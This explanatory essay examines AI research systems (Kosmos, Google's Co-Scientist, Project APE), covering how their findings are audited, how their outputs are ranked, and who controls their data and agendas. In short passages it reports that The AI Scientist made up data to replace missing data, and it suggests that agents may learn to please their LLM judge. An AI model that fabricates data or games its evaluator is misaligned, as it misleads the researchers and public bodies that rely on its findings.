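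The third was a set of 12 genes for predicting whether prostate cancer would return after treatment. It ranked pairs of patients in the right order about 61% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. Fewer than 2% of random gene sets did as well, but 37% of random sets matched it on a second measure, the size of the difference in risk. Nusrat and Nusrat consider the result plausible but uncertain.

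Three hypotheses are too few to give an error rate, but they do suggest that the 79.4% figure is a poor guide to how many of Kosmos's discoveries will hold up, since a report can describe a correlation correctly and still be wrong about its importance. The audit was fairly simple, and a client with a statistician could repeat it for every report.

Edison has not released the code for Kosmos, according to Scripps AI Enablement's *Kosmos*, an entry in a catalog of research tools. Outsiders therefore can't easily repeat the experiment that Luo and colleagues ran on The AI Scientist, in which they rearranged its test results and saw its choices change.

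The comparison with unpublished human work is more encouraging. Kosmos analyzed data on the brains of cooled mice before the researchers who had collected it released their own results. Kosmos and the researchers singled out the same chemical pathway, and nine of the 15 substances Kosmos ranked highest were also in the researchers' top 15. This is strong evidence that Kosmos can analyze data competently. Still, these researchers knew that their data contained something worth finding, whereas paying clients generally don't know this about theirs.

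### Six months of work in a day

Edison's best-known claim is that one run does as much work as a scientist does in six months. The claim comes from a poll of seven early users. Each supplied an objective, received the results from Edison, and estimated how long the same findings would have taken without AI. Their estimates averaged 6.14 months, with a standard deviation of about two and a half months.

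Respondents to the questionnaire gave calendar time, starting from the day the laboratory received the data. Scientists also teach, write grant applications and work on other projects, so six months on the calendar can be much less than six months of work. A separate question covered how many full-time employees the project would need, but the headline figure is the average number of calendar months.

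Rodriques and Hinks acknowledge that such estimates are "intrinsically suspect" and offer two cross-checks. One adds up the hours a person would need to do the work in a run. Reading 1,500 papers at 15 minutes each would take 375 hours, and 166 data analyses at two hours each would take another 332. The total is 707 hours, or about 4.1 months of full-time work. But this counts everything Kosmos did, including dead ends, and a scientist who knew the field would skip most of those papers.

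The other cross-check uses the three discoveries that people had already made, each of which took them about four months. This is better evidence, although Rodriques and Hinks do not know how much of that time the scientists spent on the discovery. The original paper for one of the three also came out before the training cutoff of the models Kosmos uses. Kosmos didn't look it up during the run, but it may have been in the models' training data.

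None of these figures subtracts the time a client spends preparing the data and checking the results. A run yields perhaps 75 to 100 claims. If checking each claim took two hours, Edison's figure for a data analysis, checking them all would take the client about a month. Tonio Buonassisi, an MIT professor whose group supplied the solar cell data, says on Edison Scientific's homepage that Kosmos found things his team had missed "despite weeks of analysis". Kosmos probably saves weeks of work on a well-prepared dataset, and may save months.

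### A company spun out of a nonprofit

Edison came out of FutureHouse, a nonprofit that set out in 2023 to build an AI scientist and developed Kosmos's predecessor, Robin. Rodriques and White (2025) explain in *Announcing Edison Scientific* that executives at six of the ten largest drug companies had asked about FutureHouse's agents. Rodriques and White thought it wrong to spend charitable money on payment systems and customer support, and they expected to raise much more from investors. FutureHouse would continue basic research in biology, while Edison would develop and sell the AI scientist.

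Sam Rodriques and Andrew White were to run both organizations "for the time being". They promised strict controls to prevent self-dealing and private benefit and to manage conflicts of interest, but the announcement does not describe these controls. The conflict is real because the same two people would decide which research the nonprofit funds and which products the company sells. The nonprofit could easily come to choose basic research that helps the company. Ruling this out would require knowing who else approves dealings between the two organizations.

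Six weeks later, Edison announced that it had raised $70 million. In *We Raised $70M to Accelerate Science* (2025), Rodriques and White wrote that academics and students would keep receiving 650 credits a month, enough for three runs, though they could not promise to continue this forever. Five months later, in May 2026, Edison replaced the monthly credits with a single grant of 2,000, enough for ten runs of the original version, and said a new free tier would follow in a few months.

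Prices for paying users changed too. At launch, a run cost $200 (200 credits), which Rodriques and Hinks called heavily discounted. By April 2026, Edison Scientific's *Get Edison* listed a subscription of 650 credits for $200 a month, or about $62 a run for anyone who used them all. Edison withdrew that subscription in May, and people must now apply for access to the new version. In June, Edison Scientific's *Agents* still listed the original version, now called Kosmos Legacy, at 200 credits. Companies negotiate their own prices.

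The largest announced client is Incyte, an American drug company best known for the blood cancer drug Jakafi. Its scientists will first use Kosmos to find and assess targets, the molecules that a drug acts on, and to connect laboratory results with patient data. The two companies plan to evaluate how well this works themselves, according to BioPharm International. This is normal for a commercial contract, but it means that most of the evidence on whether Kosmos leads to better drugs will belong to companies with an interest in a favorable result.

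### Who keeps the data and the findings

According to Edison Scientific's *FAQ*, questions and results stay private unless the user chooses to share them. Academics will usually want to publish, but a drug company may prefer to keep a promising target secret until it has a patent, and has little reason ever to publish the targets that failed. Other companies may then pay for runs that lead them to the same failed targets.

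Neither the FAQ nor Edison's announcements of its deals with drug companies cover who owns a discovery or whether Edison has any claim on a resulting patent. A client would have to settle both questions in the contract, along with the right to publish. The city in the earlier bus example would have to do the same, but there the public might also expect to read the report.

Edison does not train its models on uploaded data files without explicit permission, but it may train them on a user's inputs and outputs unless the user opts out. On that wording, a laboratory's measurements stay private by default, while its question and Kosmos's report may both become training data. For many scientists, the question is the more sensitive of the two, because a competitor could learn from it where to look.

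Deals with large clients include training models on the clients' data. Rodriques writes that partners can have the models behind Kosmos trained on their own experiments and reasoning, to give them a lasting advantage. Fierce Biotech's *Incyte inks deal with Edison Scientific to train AI through drug discovery* reports that Incyte's head of research sees an opportunity for the company's data to help train Kosmos. In the same article, Rodriques describes a system in which "every experiment, every clinical readout and every decision improves the underlying models".

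Who benefits depends on whose models those are. If Incyte's data improve only Incyte's copy, the benefit stays with Incyte. If they improve the models that Edison offers to everyone, Incyte's competitors gain too, and Edison gains most. Edison says on its homepage that companies can run the system in their own environment and control the training, which suggests the first arrangement. Smaller clients, who use Edison's servers and may never open the settings page, have less protection.

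A supplier can also learn without training a model. Edison places its own scientists in clients' teams, and Rodriques says many of the new version's features came from watching researchers use the old one. People who have worked with several drug companies will know which diseases and methods are attracting interest, even if they never reveal a client's data. That knowledge would help a supplier that wanted to choose its own projects.

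### The questions a client can afford

A run costs $200 or less, far less than the data it needs. The study of cooled mice used only 17 animals, but it required brain injections, a wait of at least three weeks and a mass spectrometer. The original Kosmos could not fetch public data by itself, handled no more than about 5 gigabytes, and did poorly with raw images and raw genetic sequences. It worked best on clean, well-labeled tables. The people who can ask it good questions are therefore mostly those who already have good data or the staff to prepare public data. A laboratory studying a neglected disease may have neither, in which case a discount on runs won't help it much.

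Cheap runs widen the agenda for scientists who do have data, because they can try ideas that would never justify six months of a postdoctoral researcher's time. Academics with ten free runs will still have to choose carefully, while a drug company with its own installation can run Kosmos on its data continuously. Edison has also offered academics grants of 20,000 credits, or 100 runs, by application. Whoever judges those applications decides which questions get the runs, much as a research funder would.

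In June 2026, Edison Scientific (2026) announced its most recent partnership, which will create new biotechnology companies with Population Health Partners, an investment firm behind the obesity drug company Metsera. Kosmos is to help identify opportunities as well as analyze the data afterwards. The first project concerns a drug already in clinical trials that could affect a tenth of the world's population. The partners have also named heart disease, inflammatory lung disease and gastrointestinal disease, which are common conditions with large markets. People at the two firms chose these areas, but within each one, Kosmos may now influence which drugs the partners build companies around, well before anyone chooses a research question.

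## Google's Co-Scientist: hypotheses tested by laboratories

Kosmos analyzes data that a client has already collected. Google's Co-Scientist is used earlier, when a scientist has a goal but no experiment yet. It returns a ranked list of hypotheses with plans for testing them, but runs no experiments itself. Google presented the system in early 2025, and *Accelerating scientific discovery with Co-Scientist* (Gottweis, Weng and colleagues, 2026) describes its trials with university laboratories. All the agents in that study ran on Gemini 2.0, which Google has since replaced, so a current version would probably do better.

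### From a goal to a ranked list

The scientist writes a research goal, which can be a sentence or a long document with hundreds of papers attached. Co-Scientist extracts the constraints on an answer and the criteria for judging hypotheses from this goal. Google's default criteria include plausibility, novelty, testability and safety, and the scientist can add others. The testability criterion counts against ideas that no available experiment could test.

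A Supervisor agent then assigns work to the other agents. The Generation agent searches the web for papers and writes the first hypotheses, sometimes by simulating a debate among experts. The Reflection agent acts as a peer reviewer. It discards ideas with obvious flaws, searches the literature on the rest, and can break a hypothesis into its assumptions to check each one separately. Searching helps it recognize ideas that have already been published, which it gave an average novelty score of 2.4 out of 10 with search and 6.1 without.

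The Ranking agent runs a tournament that compares hypotheses in pairs. For the leading hypotheses, it simulates a debate of several turns before picking a winner, and for the others it makes a single comparison. A Proximity agent measures how similar the hypotheses are, so that similar ones are paired more often. The Evolution agent writes new hypotheses based on the leading ones, for example by combining two of them or by simplifying one to make it easier to test. The originals stay in the tournament and compete with the new versions.

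Finally, the Meta-review agent looks for patterns in the reviews and debates and adds its advice to the other agents' instructions. Gottweis and colleagues give the example of a drug proposed for ALS, a fatal disease of the nerve cells that control movement. The drug can't get from the blood into the brain, and perhaps nine in ten reviews mention this. The Meta-review agent then makes sure that all later reviews check for the problem. It also writes the final overview, which it can format as a grant application to the US National Institutes of Health.

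Scientists can step in during the run to change the goal, review hypotheses or enter their own ideas in the tournament.

### What the ranking measures

Co-Scientist ranks hypotheses by Elo rating, a system that chess players use. Every new hypothesis starts at 1,200 points. When hypothesis A meets hypothesis B, the difference between their ratings gives A's expected score, which is roughly its chance of winning:

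E = 1 / (1 + 10^((R_B − R_A)/400))

Suppose a new hypothesis, rated 1,200, is matched against one rated 1,400. Its expected score is 1/(1 + 10^0.5), or about 0.24. The winner of a match gains K × (1 − E) points and the loser drops by the same number, where E is the winner's expected score and K sets how much a single match counts. If K is 32, a common value in chess, and the new hypothesis wins, it gains 32 × 0.76, or about 24 points. Its rating rises to 1,224 and its opponent's falls to 1,376. If the favorite wins instead, it gains only about 8 points, and the new hypothesis loses the same number.

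In Co-Scientist's tournament, a language model picks the winner of each match after reading arguments for both hypotheses, without the fixed rules that decide a chess game and without any new measurements. The ratings are relative, so if every hypothesis is false, a false one will still finish first.

The system's reviews are only a weak guide to what is true. Gottweis and colleagues tested the Reflection agent on GPQA, a set of difficult science questions with known answers. Even with search, the agent's area under the curve was 0.651, meaning it scored a right answer above a wrong one about 65% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing.

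Across 203 research goals, hypotheses from late in a run had higher Elo ratings than early ones. Gottweis and colleagues take this as a sign that the system improves its own ideas, and it may well do so. But the agents also receive feedback on which arguments win, and Google Research said in its original announcement that the self-improvement relies on these ratings. Some of the increase could therefore come from the agents learning what the judge rates highly, as probably happened when ScientistTwo revised its papers for ScholarPeer.

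A better but small test used human experts, who ranked the output of Co-Scientist and three ordinary models from 1 (best) to 4 for 11 goals. Co-Scientist had the best average rank, 2.36. Random ranking would have given each system an average of 2.5, and with 11 goals a difference of 0.14 could easily be luck. Gottweis and colleagues agree that reliable conclusions need larger studies.

### From the list to the laboratory

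The most important evidence comes from laboratory experiments. Gottweis and colleagues first looked for existing drugs that might treat acute myeloid leukemia (AML), an aggressive blood cancer. People limited the search to 2,300 approved drugs and 34 types of cancer, and chose AML for the laboratory because patients who relapse have few good options. Oncologists picked five of the 30 top-ranked candidates, favoring drugs that act on several of the processes behind relapse and resistance to treatment. Three of the five slowed or stopped the growth of AML cells in a dish.

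The team then asked for candidates with no earlier laboratory evidence against AML, and gave the system no expert feedback. Gottweis and colleagues describe these candidates as proposed "without oversight", but experts again chose which three to test. One of the three, a compound called KIRA6, worked.

The liver study took place at Stanford, where Gary Peltz's group grows organoids, tiny pieces of human liver tissue, to study fibrosis (scarring). The researchers asked Co-Scientist which epigenetic changes (changes in how cells switch genes on and off) a drug should target. Experts selected three of the top-ranked hypotheses, and Co-Scientist named drugs for them. Two of the three drugs reduced scarring without poisoning the cells. One of them, vorinostat, already has US approval as a cancer drug, which could shorten the route to patients. *AI-assisted Drug Re-purposing for Human Liver Fibrosis*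 (Guan, Inchai and colleagues, 2025) describes the full experiment, which assessed 14 drugs.

| Test | Who chose from the list | Tested | Worked |
|---|---|---|---|
| AML, approved drugs | Oncologists, from 30 candidates | 5 | 3 |
| AML, no earlier laboratory evidence | Domain experts | 3 | 1 |
| Liver fibrosis | Experts, from the top-ranked hypotheses | 3 | 2 |

Six out of 11 is encouraging, but many drugs harm cancer cells in a dish, so the result is hard to interpret without knowing how often drugs chosen in other ways would have worked. Gottweis and colleagues give no success rate for drugs that oncologists picked unaided, or for drugs picked at random from the 2,300, which would be like the random genes that Nusrat and Nusrat used to audit Kosmos. They also report no tests of the 25 candidates that the oncologists passed over, so the figure is the success rate of Co-Scientist and the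 experts together.

KIRA6 also looks less promising across all four AML lines than in the best one. The researchers measured the concentration at which the drug had half of its maximum effect. This was 10 nanomolar for the AML line KG-1a and 180 for a line of non-cancerous cells, an 18-fold gap that Gottweis and colleagues point to as a possible window for treatment. But the other three AML lines needed 144, 870 and 1,750 nanomolar, so two of them needed about five and ten times as much of the drug as the non-cancerous cells did. Gottweis and colleagues suggest that KIRA6 may work best against primitive, stem-like leukemia cells such as KG-1a. That hypothesis is reasonable to test next, but so far it rests on very few cell lines.

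Co-Scientist also proposed seven drug combinations. In one acute myeloid leukemia (AML) cell line, most of the combinations worked better than the drugs' separate effects would predict. In the KG-1a cell line, the results were mixed, and some drugs weakened each other's effects.

Gottweis and colleagues call the cell experiments a viability check and warn that a drug that works in a dish can fail in a patient because the body breaks it down or the tumor's surroundings protect the tumor. *The Calibration Turn in AI-Assisted Research* (2026), a paper on matching claims to evidence, allows the conclusion that the system generated candidates "that received in vitro support in expert-guided settings", but would not allow calling them treatments.

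The laboratory scientists were not independent of Google. Peltz co-wrote the *Nature* paper with Google's staff, and several Google researchers co-wrote the liver study. Still, the *Nature* paper reports the drugs that failed.

### How new the ideas were

One objection to the AML drugs is that other people had thought of them first. Binimetinib, the most potent of the original five, had already been through a phase II trial in AML patients who had RAS mutations and whose disease had returned or resisted treatment, and it did little for them. Gottweis and colleagues reply that Co-Scientist proposed a different use, as part of the first treatment for new patients, without selecting them by mutation. This is a fair answer, but when they later asked the system which patients would suit the drug best, it picked frail people who had already had many treatments, and who seem similar to the patients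 in the failed trial.

The objection is weaker for KIRA6. Other researchers had linked its target, the protein IRE1α, to AML, but Co-Scientist found no earlier work on this compound. In its review, the system mentioned the earlier research and rated the idea moderately novel, which seems about right.

A test in microbiology avoided the problem by asking a question whose answer was not yet public. José Penadés's group at Imperial College London had worked out how certain pieces of DNA, some of which carry genes for antibiotic resistance, spread between very different species of bacteria. These pieces build their own protein shells but need tails from phages, the viruses that infect bacteria. The group had found that the pieces can use tails from many kinds of phage, which lets them enter many kinds of bacteria. The researchers gave Co-Scientist a little background and asked how the spread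 happens. Its top-ranked hypothesis, produced within two days, matched their unpublished finding.

This result is impressive, and harder to dismiss than another drug that kills cells in a dish, but it was obtained under the most favorable conditions for such a system. The researchers already knew that the question had an interesting answer, and they could word the goal accordingly. If they had asked the system before starting their own experiments, they would have received the same list without knowing whether to believe the top entry. *Scientific slop*, a paper on generative AI and the integrity of genomics, counts both this result and the liver study as preliminary.

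### Systems that learn from the experiments

Co-Scientist's tournament ends before the laboratory work begins, but Robin, which FutureHouse built before Kosmos, also uses the results of experiments. People chose the disease for Robin to work on, dry age-related macular degeneration, which damages central vision. Robin chose the mechanism to target and proposed drugs and experiments. People tested the drugs on cells in the laboratory, and Robin analyzed the results and suggested what to try next. Its leading candidate was ripasudil, a drug that doctors already use for glaucoma.

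Ross King's group at Chalmers University of Technology in Sweden went further and gave the laboratory work to a robot called Eve, the successor to Adam. The group has added language models and automated reasoning to Eve. *AI scientist autonomously generates and validates new biological discoveries* (Wik, 2026), an article for the university, describes a system that finds questions about brewer's yeast, recommends experiments, evaluates the results and uses them to refine its hypotheses.

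Here the AI chose the hypotheses, but people decided nearly everything else. They picked the organism, supplied data on its genome and metabolism along with the findings of earlier studies, and provided the robot. The system can only produce findings about yeast from what Eve can measure, so choosing the equipment also means choosing the research area. Wik's article doesn't report how many hypotheses the system tested or how many failed, so its success rate can't be compared with Co-Scientist's. King says that people remain essential for setting priorities, though he expects later systems to become "valuable partners".

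### Who decides what gets tested

In the AML study, a clinician spent less than an hour writing the goal, and the final review and selection took about three hours. In those few hours, people made the decisions that mattered most for the agenda by choosing the disease and cutting 30 candidates to five. Co-Scientist did far more of the work, but even its top-ranked drug would not have been tested if the oncologists had disliked the mechanism.

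They had to choose because biomedical tests are slow and expensive, and often settle only part of the question. *Closing the Loop in AI-Driven Biomedical Discovery* (Fang, Li and colleagues, 2026) contrasts this with mathematics, where a computer can often check a candidate solution at almost no cost, so a system can try huge numbers of them. When there are many more proposals than a laboratory can test, its owner decides which ones can become findings.

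Laboratories will tend to choose hypotheses they are already equipped to test. Peltz's group had published its liver organoids in 2021, so it could test ideas about fibrosis within its existing program. An equally good hypothesis about a disease that nobody can model in a dish would have had to wait. Commercial laboratories also have a financial reason to be selective, since a cheap drug whose patent has expired may help patients without earning anyone much money. These constraints are not new, but AI adds to the number of hypotheses waiting to be tested. For example, agents at Purdue University have proposed a series of laboratory experiments that remain untested, according to Gusev and Bernal Neira.

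They also expect that self-driving laboratories, where an algorithm chooses experiments and robots run them, could make testing much cheaper. This would give the owner less control over individual hypotheses, because there would be less need to pick five out of 30. The owner would still decide what the robots can measure and who can use them.

Google also has some influence, because it wrote the default criteria. Co-Scientist relies on papers that are free to read, so it can miss important work behind paywalls. Scientists publish few negative results, so it may also suggest a drug that another laboratory has already found useless. Gottweis and colleagues warn that such systems could also make research directions more alike. Their experiments did not test this, but it seems plausible if many groups working on the same disease give the same system similar goals.

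At first, Google gave access only to scientists and teams it worked with. In May 2026 it announced that researchers would be able to use Co-Scientist through a tool called Hypothesis Generation, according to Google's *4 ways researchers are collaborating with Co-Scientist to solve big problems*. Google's *Gemini for Science* describes the tool as a prototype on Google Labs, the company's site for experimental products. A laboratory that comes to depend on it therefore has little assurance that it will stay available in its present form. Google DeepMind (2026) is testing the link to AlphaFold, its model for predicting the shapes of proteins, only in selected collaborations. Some governments have separate access agreements.

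Researchers who don't want to depend on Google can build something similar. Gottweis and colleagues published the agents' prompts and an outline of their logic, and the design works with other companies' models. These researchers would have to pay for the computing and would still need a laboratory.

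## Project APE: automated evaluation of public policies

Co-Scientist's hypotheses had to be tested in a laboratory, but economists can often test a hypothesis about a public policy with records that governments have already published. In early 2026, the Social Catalyst Lab at the University of Zurich launched Autonomous Policy Evaluation (APE), a project to automate this work. Its agents find a policy question, fetch public data, estimate the policy's effect and write a paper. The lab, quoted in the catalog entry *Project APE* (2026), says it built APE because most policies, "probably millions of them globally", never get a rigorous evaluation. It also warns that the papers "should not be used for evidence-based policy making".

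### From a policy to a paper

According to Big Muddy Blog's *An end to end AI pipeline for policy evaluation papers* (2026), a person starts each run by answering a short list of questions about the policy domain, the method, whether to use modern or historical data, how much risk to take, and any other preferences. The person can therefore set the research area and narrow the choice of method before the agent proposes anything.

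Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, then generates ideas, downloads data, writes the analysis in the statistics language R and drafts the paper. According to Social Catalyst Lab's *Project APE*, eleven other models from seven companies rank the ideas, audit the code and review the drafts. The reviews come in stages, with separate checks of the overall design, any economic theory, the tables and charts, and the prose. Simulated referee reports follow, and the agent revises the paper.

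If the data for a question are unavailable, the agent moves on to another. This rule is sensible, given that The AI Scientist sometimes made up data to replace missing or awkward data. But it also means the agent can drop a question for lack of data, however worthwhile the question is.

The lab publishes all its papers, including the failures, with their code and data, so readers see a much less selective sample than in The AI Scientist's workshop test. The agents also save a timestamped research plan before the analysis, so readers can check whether the plan changed once the results were in. The public files leave out the code for the agents and the tournament, according to SourcePulse's *ape-papers*. Outsiders can therefore audit a finished paper but can't rerun the agents with altered inputs to see how their choices change.

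### Difference in differences

Most of the papers use a method called difference in differences. It compares how an outcome changed where a policy took effect with how it changed where the policy did not. For the city that halved some of its bus fares, the calculation needs four numbers, here in trips per day:

| | Before | After | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Routes with the lower fare | 10,000 | 11,500 | +1,500 |
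| Other routes | 8,000 | 8,600 | +600 |

The estimated effect is 1,500 − 600, or 900 extra trips a day, which is 9% of the original 10,000. A simple before-and-after comparison would have attributed all 1,500 extra trips to the fare cut.

The method assumes that without the cut, ridership on the cheaper routes would have grown by the same 600 trips as on the others. Economists call this assumption parallel trends, and nobody can observe whether it holds. Even with only four numbers, the analyst has choices to make. Ridership on the other routes grew by 7.5%. If the cheaper routes would have grown by the same percentage without the cut, they would have reached 10,750 trips, so the cut added only 750. If the new college campus brought 400 trips to one of the cheaper routes, the original estimate of 900 falls to 500.

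Economists look for such problems by checking whether the two groups followed similar trends in earlier years. They also run placebo tests, such as pretending that the cut came a year earlier, which should show no effect. Neither check would detect a campus that opened in the same month as the fare cut, so somebody has to know that it opened.

Goldsmith-Pinkham (2026), in *AI One-Shot Papers*, argues that difference in differences is a risky default for agents because it looks mechanical but depends on judgment. Of the 592 APE papers he counted, 64% reported using it or the closely related event study. Only about 35% of recent National Bureau of Economic Research working papers in empirical microeconomics even mention the method. People may have caused some of the difference by requesting a method in the starting questions, but the agents also search for policy changes that suit it.

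The method limits which policies the agents can study. It works best for a policy that took effect on a known date in some places but not in others. A national tax reform that reaches everyone on the same day leaves no comparison group.

### The tournament

The lab rates the papers by comparing them in pairs, both with each other and with 43 published papers by human economists, nine from the *American Economic Review* and 34 from the *American Economic Journal: Economic Policy*. A single language model, Google's Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite, judges the pairs without being told which papers an AI wrote. It judges each pair twice, with the order swapped, because language models tend to favor a paper because of where it appears in the pair. The lab chose a model from a different company than the one whose model wrote the papers, since models may also favor their own work.

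According to *Following the Crowd* (Zampa, 2026), the judge is instructed to reward new questions that challenge conventional wisdom, credible methods even when they find no effect, and frankness about limitations. It is also instructed to mark papers down for weak designs, failed placebo tests and shallow analysis.

The results feed into TrueSkill, a rating system that Microsoft developed. Elo, which Co-Scientist uses, gives each competitor one number. TrueSkill gives each paper two, an estimate of its quality (μ) and the uncertainty of that estimate (σ), and ranks papers by a cautious score:

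score = μ − 3σ

Under TrueSkill's usual settings, a new paper starts with an estimate of 25 and an uncertainty of 8.33, so its score is 0. If it beats another new paper, its estimate rises to about 29.4 and its uncertainty falls to about 7.2, for a score of about 7.9. A paper can't reach the top with one lucky win, because its uncertainty is still large. Papers that fail the lab's scans for invented data or its replication tests receive extra losses as a penalty.

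The project had 264 papers in February 2026 and 1,000 by April 13. *The Ideation Bottleneck* (Li, 2026), which uses data from about the same time in April, reports that human papers won 82.9% of their matches against AI papers. The AI papers therefore won at most about 17%, up from 3.5% in February. A different model, Gemini 3 Flash, judged the February matches, so the increase doesn't show that the papers got better.

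An APE paper that loses to these opponents isn't necessarily bad. Most economists never publish in the *American Economic Review*, and a government department that commissions an evaluation rarely gets a paper of that standard. The tournament doesn't measure whether an APE paper is better than the evaluation a public body would otherwise have bought, or better than no evaluation at all.

### What the judge can miss

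The judge compares finished papers. It can detect a missing placebo test or a conclusion that goes beyond the results in the tables. But it might miss that the agent downloaded the wrong year of data, because the paper could read just as well. The replication tests don't fully solve this problem, since they check that the code runs and produces the reported output.

*Beyond fabrication* (2026) examines such errors in papers by nine other AI research agents. Most of the unsupported numbers were real values attached to the wrong experiment, metric or run. Almost all of them passed a check that the value appeared somewhere in the agent's files. Changing the judge's setup also doubled the number of papers that passed, so a pass rate depends partly on how the judge is set up.

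The same is true of the number of errors found. In Litvak's test, the weakest AI system caught fewer than half as many planted errors as the strongest. APE's judge is a lightweight model that Google designed to handle large volumes cheaply, and it has to compare whole papers rather than look for errors, so it probably does not catch most of them.

The best evidence on errors in the papers comes from a separate check, in which David Yanagizawa-Drott, the economist behind APE, and his colleague Olaf Willner ran an AI verifier on 1,000 of them. The verifier found errors in every paper, according to a report by *The Economist* quoted in Cowen (2026), *AIs vs. humans in economics papers*. It found at least one severe error in 842 of the papers, and some of these errors invalidated the paper's main result.

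We can learn little from the fact that no paper was free of errors, because published economics doesn't do much better. *An LLM Workflow That Reproduces, Improves, and Extends Published Economics Research* (Schwartz, Andrews and Shapiro, 2026) describes an AI workflow that reran the code and data behind 4,452 articles from five economics journals and flagged discrepancies in 3,460 of them, or 78%. Many of these discrepancies may be trivial.

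The 842 papers with severe errors are more worrying. *The Economist* and Refine, a company that checks research, examined 100 papers accepted by the top five economics journals in 2026. They flagged 4,158 issues, or about 42 per paper, but found a grave error in only one paper in ten. The two checks used different tools and definitions of a serious error, and a person reviewed the serious errors flagged in the human papers, which probably removed some false alarms. Still, the gap is very wide. Even if half of the verifier's 842 verdicts were wrong, about four APE papers in ten would contain a severe error.

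These error counts come mainly from AI checkers. The lab planned to have people evaluate 1,000 papers, which would be slow but more informative, particularly if the reviewers reran the analyses. People still seemed to be better checkers in a study by the economist Abel Brodeur and colleagues, in which AI-led teams reproduced only 37% of published results and found fewer errors than human teams. The researchers consider 37% a lower bound, and newer models would probably do better.

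### Ideas and execution

Li wanted to know whether the AI papers lose to the human ones because their questions are worse or because they answer them less well. The study compares 912 APE papers with 41 of the human papers, and language models did all the scoring.

To score the ideas, one model summarized each paper's abstract and introduction in 120 to 150 words. The summary gave the research question, the gap it fills, the method and the intended contribution, but no results. Two other models, trained on past publication decisions, estimated the chance that the idea was "exceptional", meaning good enough for one of the top economics journals. The average estimate was 47.1% for the human papers and 16.5% for the AI papers.

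Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite read the full papers and rated their execution from 1 to 5 on six aspects. The human papers averaged 4.38 and the AI papers 3.84. The AI papers did about as well as the human papers on robustness checks, which repeat an analysis under different assumptions (3.91 against 3.98). They did worst on explaining why a policy had its effect (3.32 against 4.20).

The two scores use different scales, so Li converted each gap into a standardized effect size, the difference between two averages divided by the typical spread of the scores. The gap was 2.23 for ideas and 0.90 for execution. Li concludes that ideas account for about 71% of the total gap and execution for 29%.

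The 71% is 2.23 / (2.23 + 0.90). Li calls this a variance decomposition, but it doesn't estimate how much better the AI papers would do if their ideas improved. It also depends on how noisy each score is, because random scoring errors widen the spread and shrink the effect size. Execution seems to matter more for winning matches, since its correlation with tournament rank was 0.40, compared with 0.22 for ideas. That comparison isn't neutral either, because the model that scored execution also judged the tournament and presumably rewards the same qualities in both roles.

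The idea scores have a more basic problem. The models learned to predict where a paper would be published. Editors at two leading journals had already accepted all the human papers, while the lab publishes whatever its agents finish. A fairer test would include human papers that journals had rejected.

The scores for the human papers also look too high. One of the two models rated 30 of the 41 (73%) exceptional. But only nine came from a journal in that tier, and the other 32 came from a journal that the scoring instructions place one tier lower, so by that standard the model overrated at least 21 papers. Its ratings may reflect something else that published papers share, such as the way economists write introductions. Li also acknowledges that the training decisions came mainly from management research.

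Only seven of the 912 AI papers, less than 1%, beat the median human paper on both ideas and execution. By comparison, only about a quarter of the human papers would be expected to beat the human median on both, because the two scores are almost unrelated.

In an experiment by Serafin Grundl, AI systems and human economists were assigned the same causal effects to estimate, rather than choosing their own questions. Marginal Revolution's *A Comparison of Agentic AI Systems and Human Economists* (2026) reports that their median estimates were similar, but that the human economists produced more extreme estimates. AI reviewers ranked all three AI systems above the human economists, whichever model did the reviewing.

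This fits Li's view that choosing the question is the weaker part of AI research, since the human lead disappeared once everyone had the same question. But it could also mean that AI reviewers prefer the way AI systems write. If so, using a judge from another company would not remove the bias, and the AI papers' win rate in APE's tournament would understate their real deficit. Li is probably right about the direction of the effect, but the 71% figure is too fragile to base plans on.

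### Crowded and sparse fields

Zampa asked whether the agents do better on topics that economists have already written a lot about. The study measures the amount of earlier work by "literature support", which is high when many existing papers resemble the agent's new paper.

A language model first turns each abstract into a list of numbers, called an embedding, so that abstracts on similar subjects get similar lists. Zampa compared the APE and benchmark papers with about 1.67 million economics abstracts published since 2000. For each paper, the calculation takes the 100 most similar abstracts and averages their weights:

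S = (1/100) × Σ exp((s − 1)/τ)

Here s is the similarity between the two abstracts, with 1 for a perfect match, and τ sets how quickly the weight falls as similarity drops. With τ at 0.1, Zampa's main setting, an abstract with a similarity of 0.9 gets a weight of 0.37 and one at 0.7 gets 0.05. A paper on the minimum wage would probably have many close neighbors and a high score, while one on licensing beekeepers would probably have few close neighbors.

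Zampa then compared literature support with tournament ratings, adjusting for how many matches a paper had played and how many of its opponents were AI papers. One standard deviation more support went with a higher Elo rating (which the lab also reports):

| Papers | Number | Difference in Elo rating | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI | 928 | +45.0 | 6.9 to 83.1 |
| Human | 41 | +10.8 | −34.3 to 56.0 |

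The result for AI papers is fairly solid as a description of the ratings, since it stayed positive under all six values of τ that Zampa tried. It is also modest, because a 45-point advantage raises the chance of winning an even match from 50% to only about 56%, and the average human paper was 480 points ahead of the average AI paper.

The contrast with human papers is much weaker. Their interval is wide enough to include 45, so human papers could benefit just as much from a crowded field. When Zampa tested the difference between the two groups, it was statistically significant for the TrueSkill score but not for the Elo rating. The human papers are also a selected group. A paper on an obscure topic gets into a leading journal only if it is very good, which could hide any disadvantage that obscure topics have among human papers in general.

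This matters because the contrast is Zampa's main argument that the agents, rather than the judge, cause the pattern. If the judge, a language model, found papers on familiar topics more convincing, Zampa reasons, it should also give higher ratings to human papers on those topics. But 41 papers are too few to tell whether it does. The judge may also have seen earlier versions of the published papers in its training, and could recognize a good one whatever its topic. Zampa calls the evidence suggestive and recommends repeating the test with human reviewers and a broader set of human papers.

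Other research suggests that AI judges may be swayed by who wrote a paper. IZA, a labor economics institute, describes a 2025 study in which AI reviewers gave higher marks to economics papers from prestigious institutions and well-known economists, even when the content was identical. The AI reviewers also had trouble telling top research from good AI-generated papers.

### What a public body would get

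The lab set out to evaluate policies that nobody has evaluated, but its agents can work only where governments publish data, and they mostly use one method. These limits matter less for some policies. Literature support describes a topic, so a policy can be unstudied even when there is plenty of research on its topic. Economists have studied fare cuts in many cities, for example, so an agent evaluating a cut in another city would have many studies to follow. The same is probably true of thousands of local versions of well-known policies, which no university department would ever get to.

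The agents are less useful when a policy took effect everywhere at once, left no public records, or aimed at an outcome nobody measures. Suppose a city asks whether its fare cut helped poorer riders get to work. The ticket records aren't public and don't show riders' incomes, so APE's agent might instead study a fare reform elsewhere that has better data, and the resulting paper could be sound but useless to the city.

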